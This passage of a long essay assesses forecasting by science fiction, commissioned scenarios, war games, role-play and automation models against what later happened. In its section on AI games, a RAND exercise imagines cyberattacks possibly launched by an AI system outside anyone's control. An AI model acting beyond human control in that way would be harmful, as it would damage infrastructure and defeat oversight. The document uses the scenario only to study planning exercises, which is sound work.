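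Leinster got the hardware wrong, as the Computer History Museum points out. His machines run on relays, which would have been far too slow, and a single company maintains them all, whereas nobody owns the internet. The museum compares the story with the personal computer and the web, but since 2022 the chatbot has been a closer match. Leinster's users type a request in ordinary words, the machine sometimes asks a question back, and then it works out an answer that nobody had written down, unless a filter stops it. However, his narrator insists that a logic can't make a mistake or lie, whereas chatbots are notorious for making things up.

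Hindsight bias makes the story look more accurate with each new product, because each generation of readers compares it with whatever fits best.

Leinster's influence on engineers is unknown. The museum finds it hard to trace direct effects of science fiction on technology, and much easier to find scientists who first came to love their subject through stories. It also thinks Leinster probably had little first-hand knowledge of computing, though he may have read press reports about researchers such as Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 had described a desk that would store and retrieve a person's documents.

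### Counting the forgotten stories

Readers picked out Leinster's story afterwards, from everything science-fiction writers had published. Suppose a story written with no foresight has one chance in 5,000 of matching some later technology as well as his does. Among 1,000 such stories, the chance of at least one match is about 18%. Among 10,000, it is about 86%, and the expected number of matches is two.

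The match is still some evidence that Leinster had real foresight. Suppose that one writer in 100 has it, and that it raises a writer's chance of a match from one in 5,000 to one in 100. A writer who has produced a match then has about a one-in-three chance of having foresight, up from one in 100, but luck is still the more likely explanation. Grading the rest of Leinster's work would help to settle the question, and according to the museum he wrote hundreds of stories.

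These numbers are invented because nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of old science fiction and graded it. Arb Research scored the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, but only those in their nonfiction. In a review of *A Logic Named Joe*, Franson recalls reading several times that science fiction had failed to predict the personal computer and the web, and that even well-known authors in the field had said so. If those writers couldn't think of an example, correct predictions were probably rare.

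A proper study could take every story from, say, the March issues of one magazine over twenty years and record what each shows about computers before comparing the notes with what happened. It would count the many stories that show computers as robots or giant government machines, as well as the one that shows them in living rooms.

People who list prophetic novels also count loose matches as successes. In *At first I thought, this is crazy*, a Guardian article about using novels to predict wars, Oltermann (2021) mentions that John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968) has a "President Obomi". The name resembles Barack Obama's, but Obomi governs an invented African country.

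### Stories written to order

Organisations that commission fiction usually want it to raise questions. Brian David Johnson, who was the futurist at the chip maker Intel, developed science-fiction prototyping and described it in a 2011 book. Chips take years to develop, so Intel wanted to know how people might live with computers about a decade ahead. In Johnson's method, an engineer or designer picks a technology, invents a world and some characters, then introduces the technology and follows its effects on them. The plot centres on what the characters have to learn or change as a result. The team then discusses what the story taught it about the design. The postal company's tale of the pharmacist and the drone is a story of this kind.

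Johnson later moved to Arizona State University, where he adapted the approach to security threats. His laboratory calls this version threatcasting and has worked on it with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Participants hear short briefings from experts. Small groups then invent a person in a particular place who faces a threat about ten years ahead, and describe how an attacker carries it out. Next they work backwards to the present, listing what defenders could do and which events would be signs that the threat was coming. Analysts read all the groups' stories and look for threats that recur. Recurrence is weak evidence that a threat is likely, because every group has heard the same briefings.

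The French defence ministry went further and hired about ten science-fiction writers and illustrators to invent conflicts set between 2030 and 2060. It announced the project, called the Red Team, in 2019 and ran it with the university Paris Sciences et Lettres. Scientists advised on plausibility, and military staff considered how the armed forces might respond. In one published scenario, people displaced by climate change form a pirate nation. The ministry kept other scenarios secret.

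None of these three programmes seems to have published an accuracy score. The dates in the Red Team's scenarios haven't arrived, and outsiders can't grade the secret scenarios. Threatcasting is easier to check. Its earliest workshops, in 2016 and 2017, looked about ten years ahead, so a grader could now count how many of the listed warning signs have appeared.

But the stories were mainly meant to raise new questions, which scoring predictions wouldn't measure. To test whether they did, the French ministry could have asked its officers to list the threats they foresaw, shown them the scenarios, and counted the additions that the officers thought worth acting on. It could also have compared the stories with a cheaper method, such as asking people for "surprising" outcomes, which got Derbyshire and colleagues more extreme answers. Stories may still be better at raising questions such as who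 pays for the pharmacist's lost insulin, which come from following one person through an event step by step.

Commissioned fiction can also make its ending seem more likely, as scenarios did in the experiments. Planners should therefore write down the questions a story raises but use other sources to estimate its probability.

### Reading novels for signs of war

Project Cassandra used existing novels to look for warning signs of armed conflict. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of comparative literature at the University of Tübingen, persuaded the German defence ministry that literature could warn of wars. The project searched the books and the public reaction to them for tensions that were already present, and did not expect novelists to foresee events.

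In 2017 the ministry commissioned a pilot to show how studying literature could have predicted the Kosovo war and the rise of the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. According to Oltermann, Wertheimer's presentation on Kosovo described the scandal caused by a 1983 play about a massacre of Serbs and said that the Serbian Writers' Association expelled its non-Serbian members in 1986. It also described how, in the following years, stories of friendship or love between Serbs and Albanians disappeared while revisionist historical novels multiplied. An anonymous ministry official told Oltermann that this work was better than a rival, data-led pilot by the Fraunhofer research organisation, and the ministry extended the funding by two years.

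The team then scored each book from −1 to +3 on nine indicators, including censorship of the text, scandals around the author, literary prizes and narrative strategy. A higher total meant a more "dangerous" book. A Hungarian-language novel about the Yugoslav wars with no clear heroes or villains got 12 points, and an Algerian thriller about prison violence and a growing protest movement got 22. The database reached 300 books. The researchers did little of the reading themselves, and one of them says he skimmed no more than 30 novels. They relied on writers and critics from each region, so the method resembles a survey of experts as much as a study of literature.

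Wertheimer's slides, *Project Cassandra* (2024), present the next stage as a colour-coded "conflict and emotion map" that would show decision-makers where trouble was building. The team would then work with local authors on stories to counter the hostile ones.

The published cases don't show that the method can forecast. The ministry chose Kosovo and Boko Haram as cases because violence had followed, and a researcher who knows that a war broke out will find earlier quarrels among writers. In Algeria, mass protests began in February 2019, but the student who worked out how to turn the team's readings into data didn't join until that September. Some of the indicators may also measure things officials can see without reading novels, such as censorship. After 2010 Kuwait censored or banned many novels about its stateless Bidoon minority, and in 2019 it cracked down on Bidoon protesters. A government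 that censors novels about a minority is likely to suppress that minority's protests too.

A fair test would include countries where books caused scandals and no war followed. Suppose that five countries in a hundred will have a war within five years, and that the map marks four of them in red, along with 15% of the rest. About fourteen of the eighteen red countries would then stay at peace. A ministry might still find the map useful, but the Kosovo case alone would make it seem much more accurate than this.

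One of Wertheimer's slides has the same problem with a single author. It quotes a newspaper asking why the European Union hadn't known what Tom Clancy knew, because a Clancy thriller published in December 2013, a few months before Russia seized Crimea, has a Russian leader do the same. Clancy had another near hit in an earlier novel, where a pilot crashes an airliner into the US Capitol seven years before the attacks of September 2001. But his earlier novels also include a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, a war between the United States and Japan, and a Chinese invasion of Siberia. Judging his record would require the full list of his plots.

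It is unclear what Project Cassandra would count as a failure. Its website says that it shows "potentials" and does not simply predict events. The Global Ethic Institute, which hosted the research, describes on its *cassandra project* page a predictive model for conflicts that may develop over three to five years, while the ministry official spoke of five to seven. Either period would be precise enough to score forecasts against. If the team kept a dated copy of its map from 2019 or 2020, someone could now compare the colours with the wars that followed.

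## War games and role-play tested against events

Nobody has yet scored Project Cassandra's conflict map, but researchers have checked role-play forecasts against real decisions. Much of the evidence comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, who describes an exercise at the electricity company Contact Energy. In 1999 the government split up the state-owned generator, and Contact wanted to know how the new companies would trade. Its executives played the managers of those companies in simulated trading, but they ignored the result because their behaviour in the roles was so different from what they expected of the market. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

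### Acting out real disputes

To test role-play, Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts ended. The conflicts were over artists' demand for financial support from a government, American football players' claim to 55% of the league's revenue, an appliance maker's plan for a commercial partnership, a steel company's investment, a drug company's controversial product, and nurses' pay. Participants were unlikely to recognise the cases, and Green changed names in some of them.

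Everyone received a description of the conflict and a list of possible decisions that included the real one. People using unaided judgment, mostly students, chose the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, did the same and knew that Green was testing their expertise. In the role-plays, each participant took on a role before reading about the conflict. The groups then met and negotiated, usually for an hour or less, and Green counted each group's decision as one forecast.

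The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision. "Chance" is the score from picking an option at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play | Role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 | 14 |
| Commercial partnership | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 | 12 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 | 10 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 | 17 |
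| Drug company | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 | 83 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 | 22 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 | |

Unaided judgment did no better than chance overall. The game theorists' small lead over it came from the drug company conflict, in which consumers had no part in the decision and the board could pursue its own interest. In the other five conflicts, according to *Role Play Works*, game theorists were right 28% of the time, students using unaided judgment 27% and role-players 61%.

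A forecaster who ran several groups and went with the majority would have done better still. In five of the six conflicts, more than half the groups reached the real decision. The exception was the artists' protest, where the most common result was a partial concession but the real government gave in.

Six conflicts are a small sample. The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, but more than half of these were about the drug company, and groups that read the same description are likely to make the same mistake. J. Scott Armstrong, an American forecasting researcher who had long recommended role-play, supplied four of the six conflicts and most of the forecasts for them. He argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists. That may be right, but an advocate may still tend to remember conflicts that suit his method. Only 21 of the 558 game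 theorists Green approached took part, and they spent about 40 minutes on each forecast.

The list of options is a more serious problem for real forecasters, who have to write it without knowing the outcome. Role-players saw the list before they negotiated, so they knew roughly which settlements were possible. If a forecaster's list contains the eventual decision 70% of the time, and role-play is right 64% of the time when it does, overall accuracy falls to about 45%. The people who wrote the descriptions may also have known the outcome and stressed whatever led to it. For the football dispute, Armstrong avoided this by using press reports from before the negotiations began.

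A follow-up paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), covered eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgment 32% and role-players 62%. Because the cases overlap, this is only a partial replication, but it weakens the idea that the game theorists had been unlucky in the earlier study, where they had a small lead over the students.

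### Experts who remember similar cases

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method that needs only a few experts, where role-play needs a room full of volunteers. Each expert lists past conflicts that resemble the present one, rates how similar they are and notes which of the possible decisions each one ended in. An administrator then turns the answers into a forecast, for example by taking the outcome of the most similar case, so the method amounts to a base rate built from a few examples.

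On eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were correct, compared with 32% for experts who gave only an opinion. Among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% were correct. That is close to the figure for role-play, but few people have lived through a similar dispute, and a subgroup's result is less certain than the overall one.

Experts who relied on their unaided opinion did about as badly as students. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts had expected experts to beat students whichever method both used.

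Structured analogies become much more doubtful when it is unclear what counts as a similar case. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to what they called the global warming alarm movement. The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Similar cases are easy to identify for a pay dispute, but on a broad and contested question the choice of analogies goes a long way towards deciding the answer. New technologies raise the same difficulty.

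### Carriers and submarines on the floor at Newport

All these experiments concerned imminent decisions involving existing technology. For games about new technology, the best record comes from the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers spent the years between the world wars playing out naval campaigns. Vlahos (1980), in *The Blue Sword*, found 318 recorded games from 1919 to 1941. The class of 1932 spent 304 of its 326 days on them.

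A campaign began on charts, with two teams sitting behind screens and plotting their fleets on tracing paper while umpires combined the tracks on a master copy. When the fleets met, the players moved to a tiled floor and fought with lead ships less than an inch long. Each move represented three minutes of battle. The umpires worked out the damage from tables of gun ranges, visibility and armour. By the 1930s a single move could take them 57 minutes, according to a professor of war gaming at the college speaking in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026).

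Aircraft carriers were new, and these games let the Navy practice using them cheaply, hundreds of times. When the Navy's leaders asked how to use carriers, the college's president replied with figures on what players had done with them in the 1930 games. Players also found that carriers were easy to sink, a reason to keep them away from the battleships. Officers who had never flown got used to thinking about aircraft. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist, studied and taught at Newport and later commanded carriers at the Battle of Midway.

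The naval historian Norman Friedman makes the strongest case for the games. His *Winning a Future War* (2018) argues that they made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to turning the U.S. Navy from a battleship navy into a carrier navy. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he contrasts this with the Royal Navy, whose college gave students one lecture on naval aviation and a single game. The comparison gives his argument some support, but the two navies differed in many other ways, and the Americans also tested carriers in full-scale exercises every year.

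Vlahos is less flattering about what the players believed. A quarter of the college's 160-page rule book covered aircraft, but mostly in the supporting roles of scouting, laying smoke and spotting where shells fell. Players still expected battleships to decide the war. Of the 71 tactical games in which two battle lines clashed, 48 were against Britain. The great battleship duel they rehearsed never took place in the Pacific, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor wrecked much of the American battle line on the first day.

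The most consequential lesson concerned repairs. American war plans had the fleet cross the Pacific directly to relieve the Philippines. In the main game of 1933, the Americans got there and won, as they usually did, but only seven battleships came through undamaged. Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, pointed out that the nearest docks able to repair the others were thousands of miles behind them, while the Japanese could repair their ships at home and return. His report comparing this game with earlier ones went to the head of the Navy, who, Friedman says, replaced the direct advance on Manila with an advance from island to island. The Navy fought the war in much the same way.

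This lesson was reliable because it depended on distances and dry docks, which the umpires knew, and not on guesses about what a Japanese admiral would feel. The college seems to have gained little from being right. Soon afterwards the Navy moved it from the office of the chief of naval operations to the education system and stopped consulting it on new ships.

Players did much worse on submarines, which took up 3% of the rule book and were there to find the enemy's fleet and perhaps ambush a warship. Hoffman (2016), in *The American Wolf Packs*, reports that submariners, who made up 2% of the Navy's people, caused 55% of Japan's shipping losses and helped cripple its economy. He writes that the Navy "barely studied and never gamed" this campaign against merchant ships. Friedman does mention a couple of pre-war submarine games, which suggested that a submarine wouldn't last long if it had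 to follow the legal restrictions on attacking ships. Both accounts can be right, because a game could show that the restrictions were dangerous without playing out a campaign against merchant ships.

Full-scale exercises made this blind spot worse. Aircraft spotted submarines easily in them, so commanders learned to stay deep and take few risks, and one admiral threatened to remove any captain whose periscope was seen. Crews hardly practised at night. When the Navy decided in 1943 that submarines should hunt in groups, officers successfully worked out the tactics in small games, much like those at Newport, on the chequered floor of a converted hotel.

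### What Nimitz said in 1960

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later told an audience at the college that so many people had played out the war with Japan there, in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A better-known version, which makes an exception for the kamikaze attacks, took its final form in letters between Nimitz and the college in 1962. A Hoover Institution essay treats the remark as part of a myth that the college won the war by doing its job well.

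Nimitz's remark is weak evidence of foresight. He made it about fifteen years after the war, to the school that had trained him, and he had been a student there in the early 1920s, before most of the games took place. It is also false if taken literally, because the Americans did not know how good Japan's torpedoes were, and their own torpedoes often failed for the first eighteen months of the war. Americans played the Japanese side in the games and, in Friedman's view, played it as Americans.

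Even an accurate version of the remark would show only that each event had come up in at least one game. That is likely with well over two hundred strategic and tactical games on record, as it is with any large set of scenarios. The number of times an event came up in play is weak evidence of how likely it was. Of the 136 strategic games Vlahos counted, 127 were against Japan, but in the tactical games players fought Britain slightly more often than Japan. Both counts reflect what the instructors wanted to teach, although the first looks like a good forecast and the second like a bad one.

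A smaller claim that Nimitz made in December 1941, days before Pearl Harbor, has better support. He told that year's graduates that their education had taught them to think about problems in similar ways and to act independently within a common plan. This claim concerns training that several of the officers who ran the Pacific war had received.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Japanese officers also played war games, and CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* reports that they increasingly used the results as evidence for their plans. In May 1942, they spent four days aboard the battleship *Yamato* rehearsing the attack on Midway. No records survive, and the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) traces what we know of the games to one eyewitness, Mitsuo Fuchida, the pilot who had led the attack on Pearl Harbor. He felt that Matome Ugaki,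 the fleet's chief of staff, mainly wanted the games to validate the plan.

According to Fuchida, an umpire in the war game before Midway ruled that American bombers had scored nine hits on the Japanese carriers, and Ugaki cut the number to three. A month later, American aircraft sank all four carriers in the attacking force. Fuchida's account calls for caution because he wrote it years later and did not want to share the blame. An umpire's ruling isn't a forecast, but this one showed a way the plan could fail, and Ugaki, who could have acted on it, had the power to change the game's result instead.

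In the 1960s, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of war games about Vietnam called Sigma. In two of them, in April and September 1964, the American side tried to make North Vietnam give up through gradually heavier bombing. The players acting for Hanoi responded by sending more men south, which left the Americans choosing between a bigger war and a humiliating retreat. In March 1965, President Johnson's government began a similar sustained bombing campaign and landed combat troops.

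Some of the senior people who needed Sigma's warning had taken part in the game, but they could draw different conclusions from it. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, thought the mistake was bombing too little too slowly. The game couldn't settle that argument, because nobody had tried his approach against the real Hanoi. The players representing Hanoi were also Americans, but they judged the enemy's stubbornness well, which Newport's players had found harder. Historians remember Sigma partly because events bore it out, so a fair assessment of crisis games would need the results of the Pentagon's others from the period.

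### Information warfare in 1995

Between January and June 1995, the RAND Corporation ran a series of exercises on what would now be called cyberwar. Roger Molander, Andrew Riddile and Peter Wilson described them in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996). The participants were officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. They used a format called "The Day After", in which groups face a crisis set several years in the future, deal with its aftermath, and then return to the present to advise the president on what to do.

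The scenario imagined a Persian Gulf crisis in 2000. As Iran and the United States moved towards war, computer attacks disrupted phones, banking, transport and oil facilities in America and allied countries. No such crisis came that year, so the scenario failed as a dated forecast, but its elements did occur separately. For example, American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company.

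The participants' difficulties matched later events more closely than the plot did. They struggled to tell whether they were under attack, and by whom, and found that nobody in the government was clearly in charge of defending privately owned networks. The report's first recommendation was to decide who should lead that defense. President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure in 1996. Officials had already begun working on the subject after the Oklahoma City bombing, however, so it is hard to show how much the exercises contributed.

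This result was more useful than a correct date would have been, because anyone could check in 1995 whether an official had the authority to act, without waiting until 2000.

### Games about AI

Recent games about advanced AI have borrowed from all these traditions. *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers connected with the University of Cambridge helped create, puts players in charge of governments and leading AI companies. Players decide what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators determine the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws lessons from 43 games played over four years.

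Some patterns recurred. Players raced one another, which made the situation less stable. They often negotiated international agreements, but these proved hard to keep. Companies' computer security mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Companies and their governments wanted different things. Sudden crises could push the game in a new direction.

These patterns are plausible, and several will be familiar to anyone who follows the AI industry. But the researchers collected them from facilitators' experience, so they are impressions of what was common, not counts. The facilitators also applied the rules that produced the patterns. If those rules reward the team that develops a powerful system first, players will race in most games, and another hundred games would add little to what the rules already implied.

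The choice of players can also skew the result. People who give up a day for a game about AI tend to have read the same articles and to expect a race. A minister in Beijing has different information, a career at stake and colleagues who can block a decision. Players can skew even a game with simple rules. In Green's artists' protest role-play, 13 of the 14 groups reached the government's real decision or came near it, but most settled on a compromise the government didn't make. More groups of students would probably have produced more compromises.

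Changing the players in a war game can show how much the result depends on them. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso and colleagues, compared national security experts with language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their overall choices were broadly similar, but they differed on particular actions. Telling the models to imagine extreme players, such as pacifists, made little difference to how they played. Planners can now run thousands of simulated games overnight, but if one model plays them all, a recurring result may reflect only that model's tendencies.

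RAND has returned to crisis exercises with Infinite Potential, a series on advanced AI that it began publishing in 2025. Participants act as senior advisers to an American president. In one scenario they must respond to damaging cyberattacks before they know whether a foreign government, a criminal group or an AI system outside anyone's control is responsible. Players in 1995 also struggled with uncertainty about the attacker. This recurrence is more informative than repetition within one series would be, because a different generation of players faced the problem with a different technology. However, RAND's designers wrote the uncertainty into the scenario, so they are partly responsible for the players' confusion.

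Nobody seems to have scored any of these AI games against events, including the tabletop exercises that the AI Futures Project ran before it wrote *AI 2027*. Few of the games' lessons come with a date or a threshold that a grader could use.

### Using a game for the right question

Suppose the postal company plays its drone game ten times, and in eight of them the retailer cuts its delivery price within a month of the depot announcement. The company learns that a price cut is an easy response for the retailer to think of, and that its own plan would lose money if the retailer made one. It can check the loss with a calculator. But the results don't establish an 80% chance that the real retailer would cut its price, because the ten people who played the retailer probably work for the postal company.

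The timing of events in a war game is even weaker evidence of foresight, because the umpire chose it. Designers at Newport set one game in the third year of a war with Japan and planned another around a landing in the Philippines in October 1929. The real landing came in October 1944, but the designers deserve no credit for matching the month.

Role-play of a single decision comes closest to producing a probability. The company's dispute with the regulator over night flights involves few options and parties whose interests are known, roughly the conditions under which Green's groups did well. The company should choose players from outside both organisations, list the possible settlements beforehand, and discount the result somewhat because the list may be incomplete.

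On the larger question of how drones will change rural delivery, the company would do better to record where the players got stuck. For example, the regulator's team might agree to a trial and then find that nobody at the table knows who licenses flights over a school. The company can then ask the real regulator.

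## Predictions of automation and jobs

A war game can show how a retailer might respond to a plan, but it cannot include the millions of employers whose decisions determine how a new machine affects jobs. Since the 1950s, people have used stories and models to forecast those effects. Both kinds of forecast concern the number of people in work, so both can be tested against government employment figures.

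### The automatic factory and the end of work

John Diebold, a management consultant, popularized the word "automation" with his 1952 book on the coming of the automatic factory. He wanted manufacturers to redesign products and processes around self-regulating machines instead of building machines that copied workers' movements. Employment in American factories still grew from about 17 million in 1964 to more than 19 million in 1979. It is now below 13 million, and economists disagree about how much of the decline came from automation and how much from imports.

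The cost of computing explains part of the delay. Early automatic machinery suited long runs of identical parts, but at least 75% of manufactured goods came from shorter runs, according to *The future of work* (1982). Machines that could switch between products needed cheap computing. A calculation that cost 80 cents in the early 1950s cost less than one cent by 1982, adjusted for inflation.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or clean a house. AI systems can now do much of the office work he had in mind, so he was decades early on that part. Simon did not expect mass unemployment, though people often quote the line as a failed forecast of it. He thought employers would still hire people where machines had the smallest lead, in rough manual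 work and face-to-face services. American employment grew from about 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) expected work to run out. Its members, who included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum in March 1964. They argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines ("cybernation") would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Wages would then no longer spread income widely enough for people to buy the goods.

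*The Triple Revolution* (1964) did not say how fast this would happen, but it made one testable forecast. It predicted that cybernation was about to spread through services and that, if it did, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. Its evidence was a calculation that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts. Those years included two recessions, and private employers added more than nine million jobs over the next five years. *The Triple Revolution* also predicted that productivity would grow ever faster, but productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s.

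### The commission's answer

Congress responded to the same fears by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in 1966. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. They concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". In their view, machines helped to determine who lost a job and where, but total unemployment depended on whether demand grew as fast as the labour force and output per hour combined. Recent growth supported this view. Output had grown by about 4.5% a year since the end of 1960, and unemployment had fallen from 5.6% to 4.1%, later reaching 3.5%.

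The commission also examined a sample of twenty innovations and found that the average time from technical discovery to commercial product had dropped from 37 years before the First World War to 14 after the Second. A large economic effect might take another five years. It inferred that almost anything important to the economy by 1975 must already be in commercial development, so a forecaster could look ten years ahead without guessing at unknown inventions. The microprocessor, which appeared in 1971, fits this rule because it changed few workplaces before 1975.

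For the commission, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million people would be employed in 1975. The actual figure was about 85 million. The projection was too high because the Bureau assumed 3% unemployment, and 1975 brought a deep recession. Its projection of the mix of jobs was more accurate. It expected white-collar workers to make up 48% of the total, and they made up about 50%. It also expected clerical jobs to increase by more than a third, at a time when many people thought computers would replace office workers. Riche (1982) reports that the number of clerical workers rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980.

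The commission looked only ten years ahead, so its success doesn't refute predictions that work will disappear over fifty years. It was also lucky in its timing, since the economy was already booming when Congress created the commission, as The New York Review of Books noted. Its members agreed with part of the Ad Hoc Committee's remedy and recommended a guaranteed minimum income for people who couldn't work.

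### Leontief's story and Leontief's model

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief produced both a story and a model of automation's effect on jobs. He had won a Nobel prize for input-output analysis, which uses a table of what each industry buys from every other. In a 1982 passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that there were reasons to believe human labour would not remain the principal factor of production. A year later he compared workers to the farm horses that tractors had replaced, a remark that opens Autor and Salomons's *Robocalypse Now*.

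Leontief and Faye Duchin modelled the effect of computers on American employment from 1963 to 2000. They expanded the input-output table to include how many workers each industry needed in each of 53 occupations per unit of output. To represent word processors, for instance, they lowered the number of typists an industry needed per unit and raised its purchases of computers. The model then calculated the labour needed across the economy, including the labour needed to make the computers.

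Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, describe Leontief and Duchin's four scenarios for automation in the United States. The first assumed no further automation after 1980, the second slower adoption and the third faster adoption. All three required more workers than the country would have. The fourth kept the third's faster adoption but cut demand until the available workforce could meet it. In this scenario, total employment grew by 34% between 1982 and 1995, while clerical employment fell by 1.4%. Leontief and Duchin thus foresaw no mass unemployment, but the fourth scenario assumed full employment.

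Actual employment grew by about 25% over those years, and clerical employment rose by roughly a tenth. The model also projected 46% growth in the number of farmers and farm workers, but farm employment hardly changed. Hunt and Hunt traced this error to an assumption that only computers could raise productivity, so feeding more people required proportionally more farm workers.

The clerical forecast depended heavily on how much typing time a word processor would save. The studies that Leontief and Duchin cited ranged from a 20% saving to a tenfold increase in output. They chose an 80% saving and assumed that 70% of typists would have the machines by 1990. An office with 100 typists would then need 44 to do the same work (30 without the machines and 14 with them). With a 20% saving it would need 86. If people asked for twice as many pages because redrafting had become easy, the office would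 need 88 typists even with the 80% saving. Leontief and Duchin assumed that any such extra work would be temporary. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, noted a similar omission for the whole economy, since the model left out the extra demand that lower prices might bring.

Typists did become rare as managers and professionals learned to type their own documents, but that took decades. The Bureau had expected clerical jobs to grow almost as fast as all jobs through 1995, so the outcome fell between its projection and Leontief and Duchin's.

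### From tasks to jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model on those judgments and applied it to 702 occupations. Like later surveys of AI researchers, the study estimated what machines would be able to do. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually go, but many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. When word processors were new, Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* had already reported expert estimates that automation could affect 45% of all jobs.

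The United States had 147.7 million jobs in 2013 and 170.0 million in 2024. This growth refutes the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses, but not their actual claim, which was about how many jobs could be automated.

Suppose drones become able to make 40% of the deliveries that a postal company's 100 rural drivers make. Someone who equates tasks with jobs will predict the loss of 40 drivers. But if drones are worth buying for only half the routes in the first ten years, the company will still need 80 drivers. If cheaper delivery then brings in 25% more parcels, it will need 100 again, plus people to load and repair the drones.

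Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, yet the number of maids and housekeepers in the United States fell by only 0.3% between 2008 and 2018. Software can search legal documents, but American lawyers spend only about 4% of their billed hours on that. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought the outlook for radiologists was quite negative over the next five to ten years. AI now helps them read scans, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects their numbers to grow slightly because demand for healthcare is rising.

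Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, measured how automation affected jobs and workers' share of income over four decades in many industries and countries. Industries that automated lost jobs, but job gains in the industries that bought their products, and from higher total demand in the economy, made up for the losses. Workers' share of income did not recover in the same way.

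Rising demand may not offset future job losses from automation as it has in the past, because the strength of the effect depends on how much of the job the machine leaves to people. If drones made 95% of the deliveries on every route, a postal company with 100 drivers would need five, and parcel numbers would have to rise twentyfold to bring back the other 95 jobs. The Triple Revolution described a world like this in 1964, but the machines of the time were far from capable of producing it.

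### Did the models understand more, or just forecast less change?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later checked its projections for 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as being at risk. It had projected that total employment in these occupations would grow by 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 7.5%. The total was close because errors in the projections for individual occupations cancelled out.

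| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | +30% | +30% | More people planning for retirement |
| Freight and stock handlers | −1% | +28% | Online shopping |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% | Global business |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% | Readers and advertisers moving online |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% | Work moving abroad |
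| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% | Do-not-call lists and caller ID |

For the 26 occupations with complete figures, the Bureau's projections were off by an average of about 15 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 16. Ten of the 26 grew or shrank by more than 20%, and the Bureau came within ten points on only one of them, financial advisers. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market* (Heppner, 2024) found the same pattern more widely, with projections often getting the direction right but understating the size of the change.

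Ten-year projections of total employment can also be wrong. In 2007, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by occupation* projected 166.2 million jobs for 2016. The actual number that year, after the financial crisis, was 156.1 million. The projections for 2014 to 2024 were too low, with 160.3 million jobs expected for 2024, almost ten million fewer than there were.

The Bureau did better than the storytellers partly because its economists estimate how many people will want work and what goods they will buy, and allow for technology spreading slowly. Hunt and Hunt suspected that the economists had also learned caution from earlier forecasts of major changes that never happened. But as Wack warned, forecasts that assume continuity do well until there is a sharp break. The Bureau's record therefore can't show that it would foresee such a break, and its wrong forecasts for telemarketers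 and programmers suggest that it would not.

### Where things stood in 2026

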